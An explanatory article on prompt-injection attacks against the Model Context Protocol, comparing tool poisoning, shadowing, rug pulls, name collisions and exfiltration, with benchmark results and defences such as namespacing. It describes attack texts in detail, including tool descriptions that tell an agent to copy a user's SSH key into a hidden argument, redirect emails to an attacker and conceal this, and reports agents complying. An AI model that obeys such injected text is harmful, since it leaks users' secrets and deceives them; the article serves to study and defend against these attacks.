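# Attacks on the Model Context Protocol compared, and which defences stop which

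## How does MCP work, and what do the seven attack names describe?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools, such as mailboxes, file stores, databases and web services. Most of these applications are agents, which are language models that can act through software, often many times in a row, as well as write answers. MCP specifies how a program announces its tools, how an agent calls one, and what form the result takes. Attackers and security researchers have found ways to abuse most parts of this exchange, and the names for these attacks overlap a good deal.

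David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, pitched the idea for MCP to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, and the company released the protocol as open source on 25 November. Until then, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). OpenAI adopted the standard in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would do the same. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

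The current version dates from 28 July 2026 and is "stateless", meaning that each message carries everything a server needs to process it. Any copy of the server can therefore answer, which makes large services easier to run. Under the previous version, according to the Model Context Protocol project's notes on the release candidate, a client had to open a session with a remote server and attach the session's number to every later message. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement includes statements of support from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare. The release also tightened the rules for authorization, but it did not change the practice of putting text from servers in front of the model, which most of the attacks depend on.

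Use of MCP has grown quickly. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) count more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software kits in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory has over 950 servers, which millions of people use every day.

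### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works in. It contains the language model and decides which tool calls run. A server is a program that offers tools and data to the host. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that maintains a connection to that server only. The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. When a user connects it to an error-tracking service and the local file system, the editor runs two clients, one for each.

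In MCP, "server" describes a program's role, and the program can be remote or local. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over the web. A local server runs on the user's own computer, so a hostile one can do damage directly, without involving the model, unless something confines it.

All seven attacks are possible in a fairly modest deployment. Consider a developer who maintains a public software project and has connected an agent to four servers:

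- The mail server can search, read and send mail from the developer's account. The mail provider runs it, and the developer has good reason to trust it. (It is a go-between for the model and the mailbox, and should not be confused with the machine that stores the mail.)
- The file server runs on the developer's laptop and can read a folder of private documents, contracts among them.
- The issue reader fetches the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's public page. Its makers are honest, but anyone with an account can write a report.
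- The calculator does arithmetic. A third party wrote it, and the developer installed it from a registry, a public catalogue from which people download ready-made servers.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the developer asks the agent to add up the working hours mentioned in the newest issue report and email the total to a colleague.

Before the model can use any tools, the host needs a list of them. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions. A definition has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which lists the values the tool expects and may describe each of them in words. The mail server's sending tool, for example, would expect a recipient, a subject and a body. The host then merges the definitions from all four servers into one registry for the model. Hosts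 with many servers may load definitions only when needed, but there is little need for that with four.

The definitions now enter the model's context, the text a model works from when it produces its next output. The context also contains the host's instructions, the conversation so far and the developer's request. The file server's definitions are included even though that server has no part in this task.

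The model picks the issue reader and writes a call containing the tool's name and the values to give it. The model has no connection to any server, so the host intercepts the call, finds the client responsible and sends the server a `tools/call` request. The issue reader fetches the report and returns it, usually as text, though the protocol also allows images and other content. The host adds this result to the conversation. The model reads the context again, now with the report in it, and writes a call to the calculator. After one more round, it has the total and calls the mail server's sending tool.

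The errand takes three calls, and each result is added to the model's context before it chooses the next step. The calculator cannot contact the mail server because each client serves one connection. Text from the two can mix only in the model's context, where nothing in the protocol separates it.

A server can also change its tool list during a conversation. If the host has subscribed to notices of such changes, the server may send one, and the host will then typically fetch the new definitions and pass them to the model mid-conversation.

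The specification calls for hosts to get the user's consent before sharing data or running tools, and to treat tool descriptions from unverified servers as untrusted, but the protocol cannot enforce either rule. MCP governs the exchange with servers, and the Model Context Protocol overview states that it does not dictate how applications manage the context they receive. The host therefore determines whether the developer sees a tool's full definition or has to confirm an email before it is sent.

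### Why text in the context is dangerous

By the time the model writes the mail, seven parties have contributed to its context: the maker of the host, the developer, the makers of the four servers, and whoever wrote the issue report. Only the developer and the maker of the host should be giving the agent instructions, but the model receives everything as one stream of text. Hosts generally mark where a tool result begins and ends, and AI companies train their models to give less weight to the text between the marks. But the marks are also just text in the stream, and the training only makes a model less likely to follow an outsider's instructions.

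Prompt injection is text that a model obeys as an instruction, though it comes from someone other than the user or the operator who set up the application. If a line in the issue report tells the agent to attach a contract to the mail, and the agent does so, the report's writer has injected a prompt. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, traces the problem to the protocol's failure to enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It calls prompt injection "indirect" when the hostile text arrives in outside data and "direct" when it is in the user's own input. Indirect injection is the main worry with MCP because the protocol's purpose is to bring in outside text.

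Shen and colleagues consider this a new class of attack with no direct equivalent in classical software security. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, instead likens prompt injection to older injection attacks, with the model in the role of the interpreter. OWASP's comparison is more useful because it shows which defence language models lack. If a website pastes a visitor's words into a database command, the database may execute those words. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately, so that the database never treats the words as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they receive instructions and all other text in the same input.

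Tool definitions and tool results both bring outside text into the context, but they serve different purposes. A definition is supposed to influence the model. A legitimate description of the calculator may include an instruction to use it for any sum with large numbers, and the developer wants the model to follow that instruction even though a third party wrote it. A filter that removed every instruction from definitions would therefore damage legitimate tools too. A result is supposed to provide information, but issue reports often contain instructions for human readers, such as steps to reproduce a bug, so an imperative sentence in a report doesn't prove an attack.

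Attackers also benefit because users may never see a tool's definition. The *MCP Vulnerability Catalog*, a public list of known weaknesses, notes that the protocol does not require hosts to display tool descriptions, so a model can follow text that its user has had no chance to review. The developer in the example might see a tool called "add numbers" with a one-line summary, while the model reads several paragraphs.

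Servers are also supplying more text. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announces a public beta in which servers can supply Claude with skills as well as tools. A skill is a package of instructions for carrying out a kind of task. Because all of that text is meant to be followed, the only sensible test is whose instructions it contains.

Injected text can fail because the model does not follow it or because the host blocks the resulting call. MCP's design makes the attacks possible, but only tests can show how often they succeed against a given model and host.

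### Seven names, six questions

The seven common names for attacks on MCP describe different aspects of an incident, so more than one name can apply to the same incident, although people often present them as rival types. Tool poisoning and tool-result injection describe where the hostile text is located. The other five names describe aspects other than location.

| Name | Question it answers | In the example deployment |
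|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Where does the hostile text sit? | In the calculator's tool definition |
| Tool-result injection | Where does the hostile text sit? | In a public issue report, which the honest issue reader returns |
| Tool shadowing | Whose tool does it target? | The calculator's definition changes how the model uses the mail server |
| Rug pull | When does the harm arrive? | The calculator changes for the worse after the developer has approved it |
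| Supply-chain compromise | How does the attacker get in? | Through the calculator's package or the registry that distributes it |
| Confused deputy | Whose authority is misused? | The mail server's: it sends mail for someone with no right to the account |
| Exfiltration | What is lost? | Private documents, which end up with the attacker |

A single attack can fit six of the seven names. Suppose an attacker takes over the calculator's package and publishes an update (supply-chain compromise). The developer approved the calculator weeks ago, and the host accepts the new version without asking again (rug pull). The update leaves the arithmetic unchanged but adds some sentences to the tool definition (tool poisoning). Those sentences refer to the mail server and change what the model puts into outgoing messages (tool shadowing). The mail server carries out the model's request because it comes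 over the developer's own connection (confused deputy), and a contract from the documents folder is sent with the next email (exfiltration). The attacker could also have used the seventh, tool-result injection, by placing the sentences in the calculator's answers.

Real cases can also fit more than one of these names. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on WhatsApp users. A hostile server's tool description contained instructions for the model to collect the user's messages and put them in an outgoing message. The attack did not require a call to the hostile server's own tool. The *MCP Vulnerability Catalog* lists the case under a heading that includes both cross-server tool shadowing and "exfiltration". It was also tool poisoning, because the instructions were in a tool definition. Shen and colleagues cite another 2025 case as evidence for several entries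 in their catalogue, including indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration. In that case, malicious files in public GitHub repositories led an agent to call a second tool and send out data from private repositories.

Because one attack can have several names, totals by name add up to more than the number of attacks. The overlap helps defenders, since an attack that has to pass through six stages can fail at any of them. In the example, the contract would not have reached the attacker if the host had refused the changed definition, or if the mail server could write only to known colleagues. The limit on recipients would also have stopped an email to the attacker that began with a poisoned issue report, where no definition had changed.

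Tool shadowing means that a definition from one server changes how the model uses a tool from another. It is easily confused with name collisions and "shadow MCP servers". In a name collision, two tools have the same or nearly the same name, and the model or host calls the wrong one. The calculator's author could attempt tool shadowing by writing about the mail server in a description, or a name collision by offering their own sending tool under the mail server's name. OWASP uses "shadow MCP servers" to mean servers that staff set up without the approval of their organisation's security team, which need not involve an attacker.

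### How published lists divide the field

MCP-38 is a catalogue of 38 threats. Shen and colleagues worked through the protocol part by part, asking what an adversary could control, forge or exhaust at each point. They then compared the candidate threats with existing security lists and earlier research on MCP, and dropped any for which they found no documented evidence. Laboratory demonstrations counted as evidence alongside attacks in production, so each listed threat has been made to work at least once but may not be common.

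What sets the catalogue apart is its grouping. Threats belong together in MCP-38 if they call for the same class of remedy:

- Group I, semantic manipulation, calls for checking and cleaning tool definitions.
- Group II, prompt injection, calls for isolating outside content within the host.
- Group III, identity and supply chain, calls for cryptographic proof of who made a server and whether it has changed, together with careful coding.
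- Group IV, access control, calls for enforced policies on what an agent may do.
- Group V, exfiltration and abuse of resources, calls for monitoring of data flows and for quotas.

OWASP's MCP Top 10, which is still in beta, is shorter and serves a different purpose, setting priorities for organisations that run MCP systems. Several entries describe poor security management more than attacks: long-lived credentials in logs, permissions that widen over time, missing audit records, and the unapproved servers just mentioned. The wording is not yet settled. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / MCP Top 10*, an AI assessment company's rendering of beta version 0.1, includes "intent subversion" among the ten risks. OWASP's own page has no entry of that name but does list "prompt injection via contextual payloads".

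Set against the seven names, the two lists line up only in part:

| Name | Entry in MCP-38 | Remedy group | Closest entry in OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | MCP-10, MCP-11 | I | MCP03, tool poisoning |
| Tool-result injection | MCP-12, MCP-20 | I and II | MCP06, prompt injection; partly MCP03 |
| Tool shadowing | MCP-14 | I | No entry of its own |
| Rug pull | MCP-16 | III | No entry of its own |
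| Supply-chain compromise | MCP-26 | III | MCP04, supply-chain attacks |
| Confused deputy | MCP-04 | IV | No entry of its own; MCP07, weak authorization, is near |
| Exfiltration | MCP-24 | V | No entry of its own; a consequence under MCP02 |

The codes are a trap in themselves: MCP-04 is the confused deputy in one list, and MCP04 is supply-chain attacks in the other.

Grouping by remedy is more useful for someone who has to choose defences, and MCP-38 shows that four of its five groups apply to the calculator attack. But the groups overlap. Hostile text in a file that a server returns can fall under MCP-12, in the group whose remedy is to check tool definitions, although that check would never examine the file. Much the same text can fall under MCP-20, where the remedy is isolation within the host, which does fit. MCP-38 also defines cross-server shadowing inconsistently. Its summary table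 describes a conflict of names, while the full entry describes instructions that stay in the context and alter the use of another server's tool.

Rug pulls are a real threat, but Shen and colleagues go too far when they say that OWASP's earlier lists for language models and for agents contain no counterpart. Their own comparison table places rug pulls under the supply-chain entries of both lists.

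The term "tool poisoning" causes the most trouble in practice. Narrowly defined, it means hostile text in a tool definition, which the model reads before it calls any tool. OWASP's definition also includes compromised tools, plugins and their outputs, so a hostile answer from the calculator is tool poisoning under OWASP's definition but tool-result injection under the narrow one. A scanner that inspects definitions before installation may catch hostile text there, but it cannot catch text that the calculator generates only when called. Two success rates for "tool poisoning" are therefore comparable only if both studies put the hostile text in the same place.

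## How does tool poisoning work?

The term "tool poisoning", in the narrow sense of hostile text in a tool definition, comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer published it on 1 April 2025, four months after the protocol's release. Their first experiment used a calculator, and several later studies have reused it.

### The calculator experiment

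The target was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can read files on its user's computer. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected it to their own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's code only added the numbers, but the tool also took a third argument, free text named "sidenote", which played no part in the sum.

The tool's description opened with a plain line about adding numbers. A block marked as important followed, with instructions for the model to read two files and copy their contents into the sidenote. The stated reason was that the tool would not work otherwise. One file was Cursor's own MCP configuration, which often holds the credentials for a user's other servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which proves the user's identity to remote machines. The block also included instructions to explain the mathematics of addition at length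 and not to mention the files.

The attack then ran as follows:

1. Cursor fetched the definition and put all of it into the model's context.
2. The user asked for a simple sum.
3. The model read the two files, using the access it already had as a coding agent.
4. The model wrote a call to the calculator, with the numbers in their proper places and the contents of the files in the sidenote.
5. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, and the user did.
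6. The server received the call, secrets included, and returned the correct sum.

An unconfined local server could have opened the files without tool poisoning. Poisoning matters because it gives similar access to a server that runs on someone else's machine or inside a sandbox, by getting the model to fetch files the server can't open itself.

In the example deployment, when the developer asks for the total hours, a poisoned calculator definition would lead the model to read a contract through the file server and then pass it to the calculator along with the hours. The task would take four calls instead of three, and the colleague would still receive the right total.

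### Why the model complied and the user saw nothing

The model complied partly because the hostile text had the same form as an honest tool description, which can also set conditions of use, such as logging in before the first query. According to the text, the calculator needed the files, and the model could not check this. The sidenote was also a required argument, so the model had to write something there. Neither step looks harmful by itself, since coding agents read files constantly and every tool call involves filling in arguments.

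The user could have noticed the attack in the tool's description, but Cursor did not show the full text. The user then approved the call in a confirmation dialog that gave a short summary and, even when expanded, left out the stolen key.

Invariant Labs called this a vulnerability in MCP itself, arguing that the protocol places too much trust in tool descriptions. But the hidden argument was a fault in Cursor's dialog, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found large differences between hosts when it tested almost the same calculator on seven of them in November 2025. Cursor again read the files and passed on their contents without a warning. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue refused. Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow received the middle grade, "partial", which covers attacks that ran but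 met warnings or limits.

The refusals came more from the model than from the hosts. Five of the seven hosts did not check tool definitions at all, and Huang and colleagues attribute the three successful defences to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model those hosts used. But Claude Code used the same model and did worse, so the host evidently made some difference. Each grade applies to one version of a host and does not measure how often an attack succeeds. Invariant's text had also been public for seven months by the time of the tests, so a model might recognise it and still miss a new attack.

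A host that stops one poisoned tool definition can fail on another. Cline explicitly warned the user about the file-reading attack, but Huang and colleagues graded Cline unsafe in a test where the tool's description called for downloading and running a script. Cursor failed both of these tests and the other two, which used a tool that claimed priority over all others so that it could log the user's activity, and a tool that produced a deceptive link.

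Showing the arguments to the user only partly helps. Claude Desktop and Cline display all of them, according to Huang and colleagues, but a user has to scroll sideways to read a long value. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless calls that day will probably not scroll far enough to find a contract at the end of a sidenote.

### Hostile text outside the description

An attacker can put an injected instruction in a tool's main description or in its input schema, which can describe each argument. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the schema for a weather tool describes the location argument as a city name or zip code. An attacker could leave a calculator tool's main description as "adds two numbers" and put the hostile text in the description of an argument called "sidenote". A developer who read the main description carefully would find nothing wrong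 with it.

*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025) tested less obvious places for the instruction. Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, altered the software that generates a server's definitions and put the instruction in a different part of the schema each time. The host was again Cursor.

| Where the hostile text was | Result in Cursor |
|---|---|
| The data type of an argument | Cursor rejected the definition as invalid |
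| The list of required arguments | The model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected its call |
| An extra field that the schema does not normally have | The attack succeeded |
| The name of an argument | The attack succeeded |

The argument name is the most difficult case. The tool's description was clean, and its definition contained no instructions to the model, so a check for suspicious commands would find nothing. The name merely described the contents of a private key file, and the model fetched them. Legitimate tools rely on the same behaviour. For example, if an argument's name refers to an invoice number, the model is supposed to find that number.

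Kosman concludes that no field is safe, which goes somewhat further than the results support. Cursor blocked two of the four attempts with ordinary validation, which compares a value with a fixed list and needs no judgement from a model. Hosts could block the extra field in the same way by rejecting any field they did not recognise. Kosman points out, however, that the protocol does not require hosts to be as strict about data types as Cursor was. This kind of validation also cannot determine whether a name or description is honest, because the server's author has to be free to write those. The tests covered one host, with one demonstration for each field, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

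Annotations carry a different risk because the host's own software acts on them. They are optional labels in a tool definition. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post lists four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. Hosts use these labels mostly to decide when to ask for confirmation. A hostile server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a host that relies on the label may run the tool without asking.

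A false label gives the host false information without prompt injection, so it is not tool poisoning in the narrow sense. It can still help a poisoned tool by removing the one dialog in which the user might have noticed something wrong. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised the basic objection when the hints were first discussed, asking how a client could use a flag it cannot trust.

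To address this, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It does not define what makes a server trusted, and according to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust a server once it is installed. Those clients would trust the calculator in the example from the day the developer installed it.

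Even accurate labels would not stop a tool from leaking data. A tool that adds two numbers can be correctly labelled "read-only" because it changes nothing, but its arguments can still carry the text of a contract to the server's operator.

### Why the model need not call the poisoned tool

In Invariant's experiment, the attack needed the model to call the poisoned tool because that call sent the data out. But the instruction can take effect even if the model never calls the tool. The calculator's definition is in the context even when the task doesn't involve arithmetic, so an attacker can tie the instruction to another event, such as the next time the model opens a file.

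Suppose the calculator's description invents a security rule that the model must read a certain contract before any other document. When the developer asks for a summary of a project schedule, the model reads the contract, then the schedule, and writes the summary. The session log shows two calls to the file server, which the developer trusts, and none to the calculator. Because the calculator was never called, a confirmation dialog for it would not have appeared, and a strict limit on what it may do would not have helped. The host could have prevented the attack by keeping the calculator's definition out of the model's context.

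A tool that the model never calls receives no data, though, so the attacker needs another way to get the contract out of the context. The mail server could provide one. In Invariant's second experiment, a calculator's definition caused the agent to send the user's emails to the wrong address.

### How often poisoned definitions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark for tool poisoning. It uses 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each test case, language models worked from the full list of a server's genuine tools to draft a harmless user request and a poisoned tool to go with it. The researchers then checked by hand that one of the genuine tools could carry out the malicious action.

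In each trial, the researchers placed the poisoned tool definition alongside the genuine ones in the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions. They gave the model a user's request and recorded which tools it tried to call and with what arguments. They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 20 settings in all.

The number of test cases is less clear. Wang and colleagues give 1,348 in the version published in March 2026 and 1,312 in an earlier version, but the earlier version's counts for its three attack patterns add up to 1,497. *MCP-ITP*, a follow-up by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) that shares two authors with the first paper, also gives a total of 1,497.

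The three patterns differ in what sets off the attack and in what the model then does:

| What the user asks for | What the poisoned definition causes | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Something the poisoned tool appears to offer, such as the time | The model uses a genuine tool for an unrelated harmful action, such as reading a private key | 36.7% |
| Something a genuine tool does, such as creating a file | The model performs a harmful action with a genuine tool, supposedly as a security check | 26.7% |
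| Something a genuine tool does, such as sending an email | The model makes the expected call but changes an argument, such as the recipient | 46.7% |

Changing an argument worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is harder for a model to notice because the call still matches what the user wanted and only one value is wrong. The 36.7% in the first row looks too high, since the paper's results for individual models average about 31% for that pattern, but the order of the three is the same with either figure.

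An attack counted as successful only if the model called a genuine tool to complete the malicious action, which makes the success rates hard to translate into actual harm. Reading a private key counted, even though the key had not yet been sent anywhere, and the tests did not include a user who might have refused to confirm the call. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, the attack counted as failed. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failed attacks and could have been dangerous in a real deployment.

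Across the 20 settings, the mean success rate was about 37%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, followed closely by DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest, at 5.1%. These averages depend on the mix of cases, nearly half of which involve changed arguments. If the three patterns had equal weight, o1-mini's rate would be about 67%.

Attack success rates also vary with the set-up. In MCPTox, attacks built around a supposed security check succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo in at most 7% of cases, but when Li and colleagues reran the hand-written attacks of that pattern, 48.2% succeeded. An exact percentage for one model therefore deserves little weight without a second measurement.

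Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often in MCPTox, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile text and carried out the user's request. Safety training at the time mainly taught models to recognise harmful content, and Wang and colleagues argue that these attacks contain little of it, since each one asks for the ordinary use of a legitimate tool. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect attacks, because the model may just pay little attention to tool descriptions.

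That would also help to explain why Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more vulnerable. They attribute the pattern to better instruction-following, which helps attackers as well as users. The strongest evidence is that turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, by between 22 and 35 percentage points. The evidence on size is mixed. With reasoning off, the rate was 14.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 5.1% for the 14-billion one, 23.7% for the 32-billion one and 17.2% for the largest. Zhang, in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, reached the same general conclusion with nine agents and a wider range of attacks. Both studies tested 2025 models, and measurements on 2026 models differ.

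### What makes a poisoned description effective

Attack text written for tool results almost never works in a tool description. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8b with attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in the data a tool returns, by moving them into tool descriptions. With reasoning on, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the texts written for MCPTox. With reasoning off, the rates were 0% and 14%.

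The borrowed texts contained only a command. According to Wang and colleagues, an effective poisoned description needs a trigger that sets when to act, a malicious action, and a plausible justification for that action. The description of Invariant's calculator had all three. The trigger was any use of the tool, the action was to copy the files into the sidenote, and the justification was that the tool would not work otherwise.

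The trigger, which specifies when to follow the command, matters because a tool definition is in the context from the start, among many others. Without a trigger, the model has no reason to act on the command at any particular moment. A tool result arrives in the middle of a task and is the newest text in the context, so a command in it can seem like the next step even without a trigger.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The borrowed texts lacked a trigger and a justification and no longer had the advantage of being recent, so any of these differences could account for the drop. The result does show that a model's resistance to injected tool results cannot be inferred from its resistance to poisoned definitions, or vice versa.

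Wang and colleagues repeated every case with two stock openings, one that marked the text as important and one that told the model to disregard earlier instructions. These raised the average success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the "important" marking cut the success rate of attacks that changed arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%, perhaps because the model had learned to associate that marking with attacks.

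People wrote or edited all the attacks in MCPTox. Li and colleagues later automated the search for descriptions that work without a call to the poisoned tool, and achieved higher success rates than the hand-written versions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ShareLock*, spread a hidden instruction across the descriptions of several tools and report an average success rate above 90%. A reviewer who judges each tool's definition separately could approve all of them.

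## How can one server change the use of another server's tools?

A poisoned tool definition from one server can cause harm through another server's tool. Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack, called tool shadowing, in the second experiment of its April 2025 notice.

### The email experiment

The host was again Cursor, now connected to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious one offered a tool for adding numbers. According to the adding tool's description, its presence meant that the email tool had to send every email to one address, which was the attacker's. The stated reason was a problem with proxies, and the system would supposedly find the real recipient in the message body. The description also included a warning that the application would crash if the model filled in the recipient normally, and an instruction to hide all this from the user.

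When the user asked the agent to email a specific person, it called the trusted tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. It did not need to call the adding tool. The log showed only a call to a trusted tool for the task the user had requested, and the only sign of the attack was the address in the call's arguments.

In the example deployment, this could happen even if the agent never uses the calculator. Suppose the developer asks the agent to mail a contract to a colleague. The model reads the contract through the file server, then calls the mail server's sending tool with the wrong recipient. The mail server receives a well-formed request over the developer's own connection and has no way to check which recipient the developer intended. The calculator's server receives nothing, so a monitor on its traffic would find nothing.

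One weakness of Invariant's version is that an ordinary mail tool does not search the body for a second recipient, so the colleague would get no email and would probably ask where it was. An attack that added a recipient but kept the real one would avoid this.

MCP's designers intended to keep servers apart. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The March 2025 specification, which was current when Invariant ran its test, had the same rule. Shadowing doesn't break this rule, because the attacker's server only has to supply text, which the host combines with the text from all other servers in one context. The attacker doesn't have to look inside the mail server to learn its tool names, because anyone can look up those of a widely used server.

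Invariant's test was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The closest measurements in MCPTox come from cases where a poisoned definition changed an argument of a genuine tool, which was the benchmark's most successful pattern. Li and colleagues assume that the poisoned and genuine tools come from different servers, as in Invariant's experiment. Their automated attacks make the model misuse a genuine tool. Across 12 settings, the success rate ranged from 7.4% against Qwen3-8b without reasoning to 84.2% against GPT-3.5-turbo.

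In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models across 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and report a 13.9% success rate for "semantic shadowing". That figure comes from a single scenario and probably understates the problem. Their most effective descriptions named a genuine tool from the other server and had the model use it to send out a secret. Shaikh and Montaruli mostly count these as tool poisoning, but they are also shadowing under Invariant's definition.

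### Name collisions and preference manipulation

Two other kinds of interference between servers are also often called shadowing. One is a name collision, in which the tool's name no longer identifies the client that should carry the call. If the calculator's server also offers a tool called `send_email`, the host might report an error, drop one of the tools or show both to the model. If the attacker's entry replaces the genuine one, the contract will go to the calculator's server as an argument of the call, even if the model correctly chooses `send_email`.

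Collisions also happen by accident. *ClickUp MCP Server*, by Chykalophia, describes one between servers for two task managers, ClickUp and Task Master. Both servers had tools called `get_tasks` and `create_task`, so agents could not tell which server should handle a call and took unintended actions. The developer then renamed more than 170 ClickUp tools so that each name began with the product's name.

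In preference manipulation, the attacker writes a description that makes the model favour their tool over a rival, which can have a different name. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind MCPTox, describe a commercial motive, because a server that charges for each call or carries advertising earns more if models prefer it. They tested one manipulated server against five rivals with the same function in the host Cline, across eight kinds of service and five models, with ten queries for each kind.

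When a tool's description included a sentence calling it the best in the world, models chose it for every query in almost all settings. Descriptions written like advertisements looked less suspicious to reviewers but worked less reliably. With these, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the tool for 92% of queries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 63% and GPT-4o for 22%.

Wang, Li and colleagues compare these figures with 16.7%, the share that each of six servers would get if the model chose at random. They calculated this baseline, but the models did not choose at random. With one style of advertisement, GPT-4o picked the manipulated server for all ten questions about the time but for only one of ten about the weather. An honest server might be picked just as often or as rarely because of incidental wording. GPT-4o's 22% is therefore weak evidence of any effect, though chance cannot plausibly explain Gemini's results.

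The advantage may also shrink when competitors use the same trick. In a test with six manipulated time servers and two unmanipulated ones, DeepSeek-V3, Claude and Gemini always chose an unmanipulated server, and their replies expressed a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated servers.

The three attacks leave different traces:

| Attack | What the attacker writes | Which tool runs | What the log shows |
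|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shadowing | A description that changes how the model uses a trusted tool | The trusted tool, used in a way the user did not ask for | Only the trusted tool |
| Name collision | A name that matches a trusted tool's | The attacker's tool | The expected name, which is misleading unless the log also records the server |
| Preference manipulation | A name or description that makes the attacker's tool more attractive | The attacker's tool | The attacker's tool, under its own name |

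Published definitions often blur these differences. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool shadowing" to mean a tool or server whose name and description closely mimic those of a trusted one. It lists tool-name squatting as a separate attack, although both are closer to a name collision than to Invariant's experiment. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, quotes Elena Cross's definition, in which a malicious server can "override or intercept" calls to a trusted one, which could cover a collision as well as a redirected email. Shen and colleagues found that earlier studies used "name collision" and "shadowing attack" inconsistently.

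The meaning given to "tool shadowing" affects which defence looks sufficient. Unique tool names partly prevent the mimicry described in *MCP-DPT*, but they don't prevent the attack in the email experiment.

### What unique names can and cannot stop

MCP leaves it to the host to handle tools that share a name. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), names should be unique within one server, and a client that combines several servers should have a way to tell duplicates apart. It suggests prefixing each tool's name with a server identifier. Clients should not rely on the name a server declares for itself, because two servers can declare the same one. For example, a hostile calculator server could call itself "mail". These are only recommendations, so a host can ignore them and still comply with the protocol.

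Hosts and frameworks handle duplicates in several ways:

- Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, had adopted separate namespaces by April 2026, according to *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026).
- Claude Code puts a server prefix on each tool's name, while Claude Desktop gives the model one flat list, according to *The Research*, an undated personal web page and so a weak source for current behaviour.
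- The framework Agno offers an optional prefix, which its makers recommend for anyone with several servers in Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025).
- Spring AI adds a counter, as Spring's *Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator* explains, so a second `send_email` would become `alt_1_send_email`.
- Pydantic AI refuses to register the duplicate. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, this blocked all 14 scenarios that reused a genuine tool's name before the model saw them.

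Adding a counter to duplicate names makes them unique but doesn't show who made each tool. If the mail server connected after the calculator, the genuine tool would be marked as the alternative. A prefix that the host takes from the user's own settings is more informative. Rejecting duplicate names is the strictest option, but it also blocks honest servers. A person who wanted both ClickUp and Task Master would have had to rename the tools or give up one of the servers.

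Results for collisions also depend on how researchers set up the test. For five of the 12 frameworks, the code that connects them to MCP would have failed or dropped one of the two definitions, so Shaikh and Montaruli merged the lists themselves and kept the malicious version. Their results for those five show what happens once the malicious definition has been kept, but not how often it would be.

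Unique tool names do not stop shadowing by description, and if anything, a prefix helps the attacker specify the target. The hostile description in Invariant's email experiment referred to the mail tool by a prefixed name. In the WhatsApp attack, whose text Willison reproduces, the description named both the WhatsApp server and its sending tool.

Prefixes also don't determine which server's tool the model will choose. *The Research* gives the example of a user who says "remember this" while two note-taking servers are connected. The tools have different prefixes, but the model still has to pick one, and it has little to base the choice on except the names and descriptions the two makers wrote.

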